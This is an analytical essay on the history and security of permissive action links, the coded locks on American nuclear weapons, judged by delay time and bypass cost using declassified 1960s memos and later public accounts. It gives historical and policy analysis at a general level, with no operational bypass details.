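# Delay time and bypass cost as the measure of security in nuclear use-control devices

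## Use-control locks, delay and bypass cost

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock in or on a nuclear weapon that blocks arming until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered such locks in June 1962 for American weapons stationed in Europe. PALs are part of what American officials call use control, the design features and procedures that allow authorized use of a nuclear weapon and prevent or delay unauthorized use.

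People who rate safes, vaults and secure chips usually ask how long a bypass would take, who could do it and what equipment they would need, rather than whether it is possible at all. The American government's rules for nuclear weapons mostly use similar terms, although some accounts of PALs describe them as impossible to bypass. Showing that a lock delays an unauthorized person takes different evidence from showing that nobody could ever bypass it. A lock that only causes delay provides little security unless somebody, or some mechanism, acts during that time.

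A PAL is easy to confuse with other nuclear controls and safety devices. Its code unlocks the weapon but carries no authority to use it. Separate codes that travel with the president authenticate an order, but they do not open any lock. Missile, submarine and bomber crews also need a code sent from outside, but that code acts on the missile or aircraft system. Safety devices guard against fire, lightning and crashes, and the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its Nuclear Matters Handbook, gives numerical limits for them. Before the enabling and arming signals arrive, the chance of a premature detonation in normal conditions must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. The chapter's discussion of use control sets no such limit for deliberate misuse. This is understandable, because engineers can estimate how often lightning strikes and what it does to a circuit,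 but they cannot assign a failure rate to a thief who deliberately picks the weakest point.

### Whom the lock has to stop

In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004), the computer-security researcher Steven Bellovin listed the adversaries these locks were meant to stop as enemy countries, terrorists, American troops who had gone rogue or were under pressure, and allies. He said that allies were the original motive. These adversaries differ enormously in the resources they could use to defeat a lock.

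A disturbed individual on a weapons crew is already close to the weapon and knows his job, but he has little time, and the two-person rule puts a certified colleague beside him who can recognize a wrong move. Troops under pressure are a harder case. A unit cut off in a war may hold the weapons legitimately and have its own tools and manuals, and perhaps no one in it will object.

A host government is an even harder adversary to delay. Under the NATO procedure described in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), an American custodial unit keeps the weapon until it receives a valid order to release it to the allied unit that will deliver it. A government that overpowered those custodians would have engineers, laboratories and perhaps weeks to bypass the lock.

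A coded lock may stop thieves from detonating a stolen weapon, but it does not stop them from taking it. The Department of Energy order *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) counts both theft and unauthorized detonation as deliberate unauthorized use. Thieves have to get the weapon off the site, and the search for them continues after they do. The order calls regaining a weapon inside a site "recapture" and regaining it after its removal "recovery".

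### Guessing and bypass

An attacker can get past a coded lock either by guessing, which means finding the code and opening the lock, or by bypass, which means going around the lock to get the protected result without the code.

Guessing the code is easier to analyse than bypassing the lock, because it is mostly arithmetic. Recent PAL codes have six or twelve digits, by Bellovin's account, and a weapon will permanently disable itself after too many wrong entries. If there are *N* possible codes, *m* of which arm the weapon, and the lock allows *k* tries, an attacker with no information about the code succeeds with a probability of about *km*/*N*. With six digits, one valid code and ten tries (a number invented for illustration), that is one chance in 100,000. With twelve digits, it is one in 100 billion. Without a limit on tries, an attacker entering one code every ten seconds would need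 about 116 days to try all one million six-digit codes, and on average half that to find the valid one.

None of this arithmetic touches bypass. If *G* is the time a given attacker needs to find the code and *B* the time the same attacker needs to go round the lock, the protection the lock gives is

*L* = min(*G*, *B*).

Lengthening a code from six digits to twelve multiplies the number of possible codes by a million but does not change *B*. Once guessing takes longer than bypass, extra digits add nothing against an attacker who can do either. The code can also be the weak point. Bellovin's slides include the claim that American strategic missiles had coded controls by 1974 but with the launch code set to eight zeros. If that is right, the quality of the hardware hardly mattered, because *G* was close to zero for anyone who knew the setting.

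Most of the difficulty in judging PALs therefore lies in estimating *B*, about which the public knows least. Bellovin wrote that early PALs were difficult but possible to bypass. Some carried false markings to mislead anyone without the manual, which may delay a stranger for hours but would not delay a trained technician.

### "Prevent or delay"

The Department of Defense's manual of December 1996 defined use control as the positive measures that allow authorized use and "prevent or delay unauthorized use". The department's wording for PALs, which are coded devices, was weaker because it mentioned delay but not prevention. It said PALs "delay deliberate unauthorized human acts from achieving a nuclear detonation" while making authorized use easier.

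The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), as amended in July 2022, still uses the phrase "prevent or delay" in its definition of use control. Its glossary defines "prevent" as only making an unwanted event as unlikely as possible, without "absolute assurance" that it will never happen, so prevention, like delay, is a matter of degree.

Under the Energy Department's newest text, an order of August 2026, use control ensures timely authorized use "while precluding or delaying unauthorized nuclear detonation". The department's online glossary entry, *Use Control*, has the same phrase in two versions that differ mainly in whether the measures "allow" or "ensure" authorized use. The 2026 order defines "measures" as everything that serves timely authorized use and serves to "increase the difficulty of or add to the delay in achieving" unauthorized use. Difficulty and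 delay are close to bypass cost and delay time, the two quantities needed to measure the security of these devices.

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020* (2020), by contrast, describes the purpose of a PAL as to "preclude" arming or launching until someone inserts the prescribed code, and does not mention delay. But its publishers call the handbook unofficial, "neither authoritative nor directive", and refer readers to the directives and orders for definitive guidance. Where the two disagree, the directives should count for more, and they do not guarantee that a lock will hold forever.

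### What a figure for delay has to contain

Delay time is how long a specified attacker with specified tools needs to defeat a device. Bypass cost is everything else the bypass requires, including skill, knowledge, equipment, money, and specimens to practise on. The two trade off. An attacker who has studied a spare lock for a year will usually defeat the device faster than one who has never seen it, so a device with a short delay time may still have a high bypass cost.

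It follows that a bare figure such as "six hours" means nothing. It is better to think of delay as a function,

*D*(attacker, prior knowledge, tools, end point),

and to distrust any number that leaves one of the four blank. The end point is the one people most often forget. When the Energy Department defines delay in its 2026 order, it allows for two: gaining access to the protected asset, and completing a malevolent act. Reaching the casing of a weapon is much less than producing a nuclear explosion with it, and the hours needed for one are no estimate of the hours needed for the other. A thief who only wants the fissile material has a different end point again, and may have no need of the arming circuit.

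Prior knowledge matters so much that the Defense Department controls it separately from the weapons. "Sigma 14" is the Energy Department's label for sensitive information about how a nuclear weapon might be vulnerable to a deliberate unauthorized detonation, and the category expressly includes "bypass scenarios". Under the directive as amended in 2022, the Department of Defense bars anyone with Sigma 14 access from serving on a two-person team that could give access to a weapon. In terms of the function above, the rule prevents the worst combination of attacker and knowledge, which is a person who can reach the weapon and also knows how to bypass its controls.

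A delay figure can also become outdated, because better tools or a leaked drawing can shorten the delay of an unchanged lock. The 2026 order requires the Energy Department and its contractors to reassess their measures periodically against existing and emerging threats.

### Delay against response

Delay is useful because it gives someone time to act. The Handbook makes this explicit for guarded sites, where prolonging an intruder's task gives security forces more time to engage and defeat him. Let *T* be the time from the attacker's first move to his end point, *t* the moment at which someone or something detects him, and *R* the response time, from detection until someone able to stop the attack arrives or acts. The defence works only if

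*T* − *t* > *R*.

Only the delay remaining after detection counts, and it must exceed the response time. Suppose an attack takes 120 minutes and guards need 30 minutes to respond. If an alarm sounds after 20 minutes, the guards arrive with 70 minutes to spare. If it sounds after 100 minutes, they arrive ten minutes late. If nobody ever detects the attack, no finite delay is enough. Analysts of guarded sites replace these fixed times with probabilities, but the logic is the same. Because earlier detection leaves more time to respond, the Department of Defense wants detection to happen as far from the weapon as possible.

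The condition also explains why a lock on the weapon itself is useful even behind fences, vaults and guards. Because it is the last obstacle, an intruder who sets off an outer alarm still faces its full delay. Against an insider with authorized access, the lock may provide nearly all the delay, because he is allowed through the outer layers.

But whether a lock satisfies the condition depends on the attacker. Two hours might be ample against a lone soldier if armed colleagues are minutes away. If a host government has disarmed the custodians, no guard force is coming, and *R* becomes the time the United States needs for diplomacy or a military operation. That could be days or weeks, so a delay of hours would achieve little on its own.

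Designers can also build the response into the weapon. Disablement, whether commanded or automatic, makes the protected item unusable until it is rebuilt, and American weapons can have either kind. A person must start command disablement, so *R* includes the time that person takes to decide and act. An active protection system senses an attempt to reach critical components and damages or destroys them without human involvement. *R* may then be very short because it depends on a mechanism instead of a guard force, but the sensor must still detect the attack before it is complete. According to the Handbook, neither feature is present on every weapon system.

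The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024) set a research goal of an "effective adversary delay or denial capability" that is inherent in the design or "does not require human intervention". The 2026 order that replaced it omits the sentence stating this goal but still requires research on use control.

Automatic disablement can help an adversary who wants the weapon useless and does not care to fire it, because he succeeds if the mechanism trips. The Energy Department calls this harm "denial of authorized use", and its order requires protection against it in the same sentence as protection against unauthorized use. Insiders speak of the "always/never rule", under which the weapon must always work when ordered and never otherwise. The more readily a lock destroys the weapon, the somewhat harder it becomes to ensure that the weapon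 always works when ordered.

### The claim that bypass is impossible

A rival standard holds that a PAL should be impossible to bypass, whoever the attacker is and however long he has. Bellovin reported it cautiously ("Supposedly, they cannot be bypassed") and wrote that bypassing the newest type, Category F, does not appear to be possible. He also repeated a weapons designer's comparison of the job to a tonsillectomy that starts from the wrong end of the patient, which is a claim about difficulty rather than impossibility. By his own account, he had never held a clearance and ended his research without knowing anything definite about how PALs work. Official documents occasionally use similarly absolute language. The glossary that disclaims "absolute assurance" also describes use control, together with command and control, as the framework for "absolute control" of nuclear weapons at all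 times.

The claim that bypass is "impossible" has some basis. Bellovin's reading of the safety literature suggested a design in which the vital secret is not stored in the protected module, so that nobody can learn how to arm the weapon by taking the module apart. The module also has to sit on a path that every detonation must use. If a designer achieved both, an attacker would have to rebuild a good part of the weapon. That would be practically impossible for a gang of thieves. For a state with its own weapons laboratory, it looks more like a very high bypass cost, and at some point such a state would do better to treat the stolen weapon as raw material. "Impossible" is therefore a statement about *D* that doesn't specify the attacker.

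Tests also cannot prove that a lock will resist every possible attack, no matter how many attacks fail. They can show how long a team with stated tools took to defeat it, which is useful to know even if a better team would be faster. The American departments do assess their locks, and the 2026 order still cites a joint procedure for judging use-control effectiveness that dates from January 1981. But the Department of Energy's *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026) restricts the findings, so public estimates come mostly from declassified papers, former officials and outside scholars.

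## The 1962 decision to fit locks that could be bypassed

The declassified papers behind the original decision to fit PALs state unusually plainly what the first locks could not do. Iklé (1958) had proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves about four years earlier, in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, written at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. He also wanted wider use of environmental sensors, which keep a weapon from firing until it has gone through the conditions of a real delivery.

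### How the locks came about

Congress took up the problem after members of its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which supervised the weapons programme, visited American storage sites in Western Europe in late 1960. Harold Agnew, a senior scientist at Los Alamos, went with them. On a West German airfield Agnew noticed fighter-bombers that carried American nuclear weapons and were, for practical purposes, under the control of their German pilots. He asked the young American on guard what he would do if the pilots ran for their aircraft and nobody had told him they were allowed to. The guard was unsure, and Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs.

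Burr (2014), in *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*, took this story from Agnew's recollection, which he gave years later for a documentary by Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons. The recollection would be weak evidence by itself, but the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern*, a 1961 record of a briefing for former secretary of state Dean Acheson, describes much the same scene. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, told Acheson about a base where F-84F aircraft stood ready to take off within five minutes. One American officer sat near a telephone in the pilots' ready room. One American serviceman, inside the fence with two aircraft, had custody of both their bombs. Wiesner said that the host crews could leave with the weapons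 if they chose to, and that the arrangement broke the law. Marvin Stern of the Pentagon mentioned a congressman who had found the American "key", half of a supposed two-key system, hanging on a control-room wall.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy complained that the Defense Department had not given it adequate information about the NATO arrangements, as the law required. Wiesner told Acheson that Chet Holifield, the committee's chairman, was partly right to be concerned.

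Agnew's own remedy was a coded switch. In a laboratory memo of January 1961, he described a small coded receiver inside the weapon, joined by a cable to a connector that the crew could reach. The receiver would interrupt the arming circuits until it received the right signal. He wanted it placed where it was relatively hard to reach, which provided most of its protection. Bypassing it would mean taking the weapon apart and putting it back together in working order. Because the receiver could still be reached, a lock of this kind could only delay a bypass.

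State Department officials liked the idea because it strengthened the president. In their *Atomic Stockpiles Memorandum* (July 1961), they backed an "interlock" that would leave a weapon ready for use by whoever had the key. They especially liked an electronic version that the president might release from a distance, though they understood it to be some years away. They were also reacting to a Joint Chiefs of Staff paper whose general tenor gave them the impression that unit commanders would fire "almost automatically when they consider they are under attack", without waiting for the president.

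By October 1961 the weapons laboratories had worked out what to expect of such a device. Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961) described an ideal system that would hold even against somebody with unlimited information, equipment and skill who lacked only the code. Sandia's engineers thought this ideal was probably unattainable, but they thought it feasible to demand "an undue amount of time, skill, equipment, etc.", so that people would either not try or would need "a length of time which will allow for corrective action". This requirement combined a bypass cost, a delay time and a response that the delay makes possible, which is nearly the whole delay standard. But the engineers did not specify an attacker or put a number on "undue".

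The same engineers saw that the difficulty of a bypass depended partly on the available documentation. Some manuals contained extreme detail that might help an unauthorized user. Field crews no longer needed that detail because they now replaced whole components instead of repairing them, so the engineers recommended restricting it. They also wanted any entry into a weapon to leave evidence, so that tampering could be noticed and corrected.

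*Work Being Done on the Permissive Link* (1962), a short memo apparently written by General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, after a visit to the laboratories, gives a delay time for a simple combination lock. Sandia would have the lock ready that autumn for the Jupiter missiles in Europe. Taylor considered it a feasible guard against deliberate misuse but wrote that it "merely imposes a two to four hour delay" on an intruder capable of disassembling the warhead. It was not designed to stop tampering or sabotage. The estimate is fairly complete for a delay figure because it specifies the attacker's ability, but Taylor did not describe the intruder's tools or say whether anyone had timed the job.

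Scientists at the Livermore laboratory were meanwhile working on a more ambitious system, meant to guard against an ally who seized a weapon, a psychotic who tried to fire one, a saboteur, and a thief who took a complete weapon away. They needed several more years to finish it and could build it only into new weapons. Taylor also noticed that the scientists at both laboratories had set their own objectives. Nobody had told them how well the devices had to perform, how soon they were needed, which weapons they were for, or who would hold the code.

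### Wiesner's memo of May 1962

Kennedy asked Wiesner to find out how quickly locks could go onto the weapons already overseas, and at what cost. Wiesner consulted the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency responsible for building the weapons, and answered on 29 May 1962. His memo survives as an attachment to Kennedy's order in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). "Permissive link" was the early name for a PAL. Wiesner wrote that such a link could serve any of four objectives, each technically harder than the one before:

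1. safeguarding weapons against "an individual psychotic";
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. keeping American or allied forces from using the weapons without authority during high tension or actual combat;
4. making sure that nobody could use the weapons if an organized group or a foreign power seized them by force.

He thought existing measures already met the objective about psychotics, at least in part. He said no one could fully achieve the objective about seized weapons without developing a weapon that would destroy itself when somebody tried to bypass the link, as some later locks were designed to do in some form. He set aside the legal and political requirements as outside his review.

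Wiesner laid out the objectives but did not choose one. He took the best equipment available and asked how useful it would be in operation and how soon the weapons could have it. An engineer would normally start with what a lock must achieve, and Wiesner's approach left open Taylor's question about what the devices were supposed to do. Its advantage was that it kept the discussion to equipment that existed.

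Bombs for aircraft and warheads for the longer-range missiles would get an electro-mechanical lock that needed a preset number before the weapon would work. For bombs that could not easily take this lock, the AEC proposed an interim measure, a mechanical combination lock over the socket for an arming plug. The plugs for these bombs, for short-range missiles such as Honest John and for the eight-inch shell would be kept in self-destructing safes. The AEC proposed nothing for the Davy Crockett, a tiny battlefield weapon meant for infantry close to the front. *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part II*, OpEdNews' reprint of a National Security Archive commentary, explains that the locks turned out to be too heavy for it.

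Wiesner conceded the equipment "leaves something to be desired", but he called the added protection against disturbed individuals "probably decisive". He also believed the locks "would certainly deter" military units from firing their weapons without authority in a crisis or in combat. The released text contains no figure for delay.

He supported a crash programme because hardware of development quality already existed, production could begin almost at once, and the cost was relatively small. The Livermore system was years away, and according to Taylor it would never fit the weapons already in Europe, so waiting for it meant leaving those weapons without a coded lock. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way, but that did nothing about the bombs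 already hanging under aircraft on five-minute alert. For those bombs, a lock that took hours to bypass was a large improvement over one serviceman with a rifle.

### The five options and Kennedy's choice

The AEC estimated the cost and completion date of five programmes, each broader in scope than the last. The White House figures are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

| Option | Weapons covered | Installation complete | Total cost | Spending in fiscal year 1963 |
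|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter warheads in Turkey and Italy; bombs for allied aircraft normally on quick-reaction alert (four per squadron) | June 1963 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| II | All weapons assigned to allied NATO forces, except those for British delivery systems based in Britain | October 1963 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| III | As II, with those British systems included | December 1963 | 10.2 | 8.7 |
| IV | As III, plus all American weapons committed and dispersed to NATO, except those on American systems based in Britain | March 1964 | 15.2 | 10.7 |
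| V | As IV, plus the American weapons in Britain and those for naval attack aircraft on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | 23.4 | 10.7 |

Wiesner did not recommend any of the five options. He wrote that all were technically possible and none was expensive, so the choice could rest on policy alone. On 6 June 1962 Kennedy chose option V in National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160). Option V cost eight times as much as option I and would take 14 months longer to finish. It cost $8.2 million more than option IV and would take five months longer, but required no additional first-year spending.

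NSAM 160 does not include Kennedy's reasons. The archive's historians suggest that option I was dropped "perhaps because it was considered to be inequitable", and a similar complaint would apply to any programme that locked only the allies' weapons. A plainer argument for going beyond option III is that the first three options changed nothing for American units, although the State Department had been worried about American commanders as well as foreign pilots. Wiesner named both in his objective about control in combat.

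Kennedy told the secretary of defense to submit an installation schedule as early as possible, and to consult the secretary of state about the political problems of assigning some weapons to American forces and others to allies. He also ordered the AEC's chairman to start research "on an urgent basis" into whether more advanced devices were feasible and desirable. Wiesner had more specifically wanted an electronic lock inside the electronics of every future weapon, so that it could always be locked if desired. He also wanted better devices to replace the interim combination locks, and research into self-destruction if a lock was bypassed. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*, an online collection on nuclear command, lists a further order of March 1963 that gave the lock project the highest national priority.

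### The objection about readiness

The main objection to the locks was that a weapon might not be ready when its crew had orders to use it. Stern had told Acheson that a few enemy weapons could destroy the top commands in Washington, Omaha and Norfolk, in which case nobody might ever send the order to strike. Stern said the military was not worried about this because it assumed that aircraft commanders would know a war was on and would attack as loyal Americans. A lock whose code stayed at headquarters would prevent them from doing so. Sandia Corporation engineers had also warned that central control might accidentally give the enemy a way to disable a significant part of the American arsenal.

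Wiesner answered two versions of the objection. The first was that hardware rushed into service might make the weapons less reliable. He replied that the equipment was simple and that people now generally agreed it would not reduce the weapons' inherent reliability. The second was that the number might not arrive. He called this a problem of communication and management, and thought that in its simplest form it was no harder than transmitting a "go code", which any real control over the weapons presumably required anyway. If necessary, a commander could release the number to the American custodian in the field, which would return the unit to its 1962 readiness.

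This last reply addresses readiness, but it gives up much of the lock's protection. Once the custodian has the number, an attacker can get it by overpowering him or winning him over, and the hours needed for a bypass no longer matter. The lock would still give some protection against a pilot who took off on impulse, because he would not know the number. But Wiesner's objective of control during combat depends on keeping the number from the unit when its commander will most want it. He was in effect offering a lock that would protect less as war approached. The temptation to release the number early would have been strongest where communications were bad. In February 1961 Wiesner had described a four-hour communication delay at a location that censors have removed from the record, and a code that took four hours to arrive would have been no use to aircraft that had to leave in five minutes.

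Sandia's engineers also argued that safety does not always reduce readiness, because a safer weapon can make a higher state of alert tolerable. Kennedy's halt on shipments illustrates this, since a locked weapon on a European base was more useful to the commander there than an unlocked one still in the United States.

### Which attackers a short delay stops

Taylor's estimate of two to four hours was for Sandia's simple combination lock. Wiesner probably had that lock, or a closely related one, in mind for the Jupiters. The estimate is only a rough guide to the whole programme, but it is enough to test Wiesner's claims against the rule that the delay left after detection must exceed the response time.

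The lock looks most effective against the danger Agnew saw on the runway. A pilot who scrambles without orders has minutes on the ground and perhaps an hour or two in the air, where he cannot reach the inside of the bomb. He would have to spend several hours defeating the lock before takeoff, while the weapon hung under the aircraft in view of an American guard. Even the shortest delay in Taylor's range is far longer than he has, so stopping him no longer depends on how well the guard shoots.

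"Probably decisive" also seems fair for a lone disturbed crew member. Taylor's intruder already knew how to take a warhead apart, but most soldiers did not, so the lock would delay them longer and might stop them altogether. Help would normally be minutes away. The lock's weak point is its code, which early designs split between two custodians so that neither could open the lock alone.

Wiesner's claim that the lock would "certainly deter" military units is harder to accept as worded. A delay of hours would stop the almost automatic firing that the State Department feared. It would also force a commander to order his technicians to dismantle a warhead, which he could hardly explain later as a misunderstanding. That would probably deter most officers in most crises. But a unit cut off overnight under a determined commander would have enough time to bypass the lock. The Joint Committee did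 not want to rely on deterrence in this situation. According to the archive, its members recommended moving the weapons further back so that front-line commanders about to be overrun would not decide on their own to fire them.

A lock that takes a few hours to bypass does almost nothing against a host government that has days or weeks to work on it. Officials in Washington worried about seizure by an ally. According to the archive's commentary in OpEdNews, a task force under General Partridge found during the Berlin crisis that the safeguards on weapons under American control were adequate, but recommended steps to prevent the seizure of weapons assigned to allied forces. The lock also did not protect against sabotage, because someone who only wants to ruin a weapon does not need to unlock it.

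Wiesner had conceded the point about seizure before Kennedy decided. The remedy he named, a weapon that destroyed itself under attack, was still a research project, and the Taylor memo suggests that the most promising version would only go into new weapons. The bombs and warheads already in Europe would have to rely on locks that a competent team could bypass in an afternoon, and on somebody noticing the attempt in time.

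## Public estimates for nuclear weapon locks, from dials to disabling systems

General Taylor's 1962 figure of two to four hours appears to be the only official bypass time made public for an American nuclear weapon lock. American engineers later built several more generations of locks, but writers described the difficulty of bypassing them in words instead of hours, and mostly didn't specify who would be attempting it. The only numbers they gave are code lengths, which help only in estimating how long it would take to guess a code.

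### From dials to twelve-digit codes

The earliest locks were mechanical combination locks, and public accounts disagree on how many digits they had. Some describe a three-digit first version and a later four-digit version, which let two people each hold half the combination. The US Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975), a declassified list of the devices then in use, gives five digits for the locks on artillery shells, portable nuclear mines and the Honest John missile. The archive's catalogue dates the list to 1975, but it is probably a few years younger, because the text mentions the Department of Energy, which Congress created in 1977. The stated purpose of the combination was to "prevent unauthorized use of the weapon in the intended mode". This purpose does not cover bypass, since a person who goes around the lock is not using the weapon in that mode.

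The coded switches that came next are designated by letter. Category A was an electromechanical switch for missiles with a four-digit code, or five digits in some accounts. Stevens (2001), an engineer who spent most of his career on weapon safety, writes in his history *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* that it began as a safety component. Another Sandia engineer, Donald Wilkes, had invented a switch that sat inside the weapon and closed on a particular signal from outside. After his trip to Europe, Agnew saw that the same switch could keep a weapon locked. The signal was "a code but not in a cryptographic sense". Sandia called the device a "Prescribed Action Link" until the military services insisted on "Permissive".

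Crews unlocked a category A missile on the ground with portable electronic equipment. The equipment's batteries and chargers soon became unreliable, and Sandia engineers posted to Europe had to help the troops keep it working. This was a small instance of the readiness problem that had worried the Joint Chiefs, because a dead battery could keep even authorized crews from unlocking the missile.

Category B did the same job for bombs, also with a four-digit code. Crews could operate it from the cockpit, and they could check a code, change it or relock the weapon. Later models also limited the number of wrong codes a user could enter. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) describes category C as a six-digit switch with a single code and a limit on tries. Most other accounts leave it out, and it may have been only a late version of category B.

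Sandia designed category D for the warhead of the Lance missile, and bombs and artillery shells later used it too. According to the US Department of State's list, it had six different six-digit codes, any of which would allow arming. With several codes, a president could unlock one group of weapons with a single message and keep the rest locked, provided every weapon in the group accepted a common code. Other codes were for training or for disabling the weapon. Category F worked much the same way but used twelve-digit codes.

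New locks replaced old ones slowly. Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary, wrote in his memoirs that in 1974 the secretary of defense learned that many battlefield weapons had no PAL at all, ten years after the programme Kennedy chose was due to finish. *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (Stein and Feaver, 1987) reports that in 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical dial locks rather than coded switches. A statement about how well "PALs" resist attack therefore means little unless its author says which type.

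### What a longer code buys

Each row assumes that there is one valid code and that an attacker with no information about it can enter one code every ten seconds. The real entry rate has not been published. The ten tries in the last column are also invented, because the public accounts mention a limit without giving the number.

| Digits | Possible codes | Time to try them all, with no limit | Chance of success in ten tries |
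|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,000 | 28 hours | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 12 days | 1 in 10,000 |
| 6 | 1 million | 116 days | 1 in 100,000 |
| 12 | 1 trillion | about 317,000 years | 1 in 100 billion |

These times are maximums, and an attacker would need half as long on average. A four-digit lock with no limit on attempts would stop a pilot who had little time, but a host government could try every code in just over a day.

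A limit on tries changes the kind of protection a code provides. Let *s* be the seconds needed for each try, and let *N*, *m* and *k* stand as before for the possible codes, the valid codes and the tries allowed. The chance that the attacker has succeeded by time *t* is then roughly

*P*(*t*) = (*m*/*N*) × min(*t*/*s*, *k*).

Without a limit on tries, this chance keeps rising until the attacker finds the code, which he is certain to do given enough time. With a limit, it stops rising at *km*/*N*. In the example, he has used up his ten tries after 100 seconds, and a year of privacy or a faster machine would not improve his chances. The code then provides a fixed probability that he will fail rather than a delay time, and that probability does not depend on how soon the guards arrive.

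Extra valid codes weaken this protection slightly. With the six codes of category D, the chance of guessing a valid one in ten tries is about 1 in 17,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for being able to release weapons in groups.

What happens after the last wrong code matters more, and the public accounts differ on it. Nuclear Weapon Archive describes a "lockout", which on later category B switches lasted until somebody reset the device. Stein and Feaver wrote that too many false codes leave a category D or F weapon inoperative until the factory reassembles it. If someone can reset the lock, the attacker has the same chance in each round of tries and his total chance rises with the number of rounds, whereas a weapon that needs factory reassembly limits him to one round.

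An attacker may have more than one weapon. A force that seized 100 weapons with different six-digit codes, and used ten tries on each, would have about one chance in 1,000 of opening any of them. If all 100 shared a code, the chance of finding it would be about the same, but the attackers could then open every weapon they had not already disabled, without having to find a separate code for each. Anderson (2020) explained in *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of his security engineering textbook, that designers could not accept one code for all weapons, partly because maintenance work might reveal it. They considered codes shared by small batches instead.

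Twelve digits is also about as long as a code can usefully be. Anderson wrote that the American weapons laboratories found longer codes unusable under battlefield conditions. The limit therefore came from what soldiers could enter, and at that length guessing was no longer the sensible way to attack the weapon.

The eight-zero code on American Minuteman missiles gave no protection against anyone who knew it. The code belonged to a system that controlled the missile's launch, not to a lock in the warhead, as Bellovin pointed out in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004).

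An attacker who bypasses the lock enters no codes, so neither the 317,000 years nor the one chance in 100 billion limits him. If Taylor's estimate also held for the first four-digit switches, anyone who could take a warhead apart could already bypass the lock faster than they could guess the code, and lengthening the code to six and then twelve digits did not delay them further.

### What has been said publicly about bypass

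In March 1976 Admiral Gerald Miller told a House subcommittee that the government had developed PALs "to reduce the probability of an unauthorized nuclear detonation". He repeatedly declined to give technical details because they were highly classified. He did not specify an attacker, and his claim was modest enough to be true of almost any working lock. The claim may partly reflect the equipment of the time, when mechanical locks and four-digit switches were still common.

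Dan Caldwell, writing in the journal *Survival* in 1987, was blunter about the early devices. He wrote that weapons designers had recognized these were relatively easy to bypass, so they placed later ones deep inside the weapon and, more recently, enclosed the PAL or the whole weapon so that breaking in would ruin it. This chronology fits awkwardly with the January 1961 memo in which Agnew already wanted the lock placed where it was hard to reach, though Caldwell may have had the interim locks in mind. "Relatively easy" must also mean easy for someone who understood the weapon's electronics, because a thief without that knowledge would hardly know where to begin. Read this way, Caldwell's judgement agrees with Taylor's estimate of a few hours.

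Stein and Feaver made the strongest claim and described the attacker most carefully. They imagined someone with a category D or F weapon, a set of drawings, and the technical capability of a national laboratory, and reported that experts at the time believed even this person could not cause a detonation without the code. They specified the attacker, his knowledge, his tools and his end point, as a delay figure should, but gave no time. They also did not say which experts held this belief or what tests supported it.

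Donald Cotter, who helped develop the first PALs at Sandia and presented them to officials in Washington, also wrote about them in *Managing Nuclear Operations* in 1987. Bellovin reads Cotter as hinting that category F, unlike the earlier models, was inherently impossible to bypass. Stein and Feaver had grouped categories D and F together. Both accounts could be right if D relied on a mechanism that ruined the weapon before someone could bypass the lock, while F had some further obstacle in its basic design, but nothing public confirms this. Cotter knew far more about the locks than the other authors did, but he had also spent years persuading people to adopt them.

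Among these later writers, only Bellovin gave a figure in hours. While discussing how a PAL might work, he described an arrangement and judged that an attacker would need at least several hours to analyse it. He labelled the arrangement as speculation, unsupported by any authoritative source, so his figure is not an estimate for any category of PAL. It resembles Taylor's figure, but the resemblance does not corroborate either one, because Taylor was reporting on a lock that Sandia was about to deliver and Bellovin was reasoning about one that may never have existed.

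| Device | Code length | Limit on wrong codes | Public statement about bypass | Author and date | Assumed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3, 4 or 5 digits | None reported | Delay of two to four hours, for one simple combination lock | Taylor, 1962 | Intruder able to disassemble the warhead |
| Category A | 4 digits (5 in some accounts) | None reported | Early PALs "relatively easy" to get round; no category named | Caldwell, 1987 | Not stated |
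| Category B | 4 digits | Later models only | None specific to this category | | |
| Category C | 6 digits, one code | Yes | None specific to this category | | |
| Category D | 6 digits, several codes | Yes | No detonation without the code | Stein and Feaver, 1987 | Holder of the weapon with drawings and a national laboratory's skills |
| Category F | 12 digits, several codes | Yes | Same claim as for category D | Stein and Feaver, 1987 | Same as for category D |
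| Category F | 12 digits, several codes | Yes | Hint that bypass is inherently impossible | Cotter, 1987 | Not stated |
| PALs in general | Various | Various | They "reduce the probability" of unauthorized detonation | Miller, 1976 | Not stated |
| Speculative design, not a known PAL | None given | None given | At least "several hours" | Bellovin, undated | Not stated |

It is believable that the locks became harder to bypass. Designers knew that the first ones were weak and had about 25 years to improve them, and the people best placed to know wrote about the newest ones with much more confidence. The size of the improvement is unclear because nobody can calculate a ratio between "relatively easy" and "unable". The strongest statements also date from 1987, so they describe the tools and knowledge of that time.

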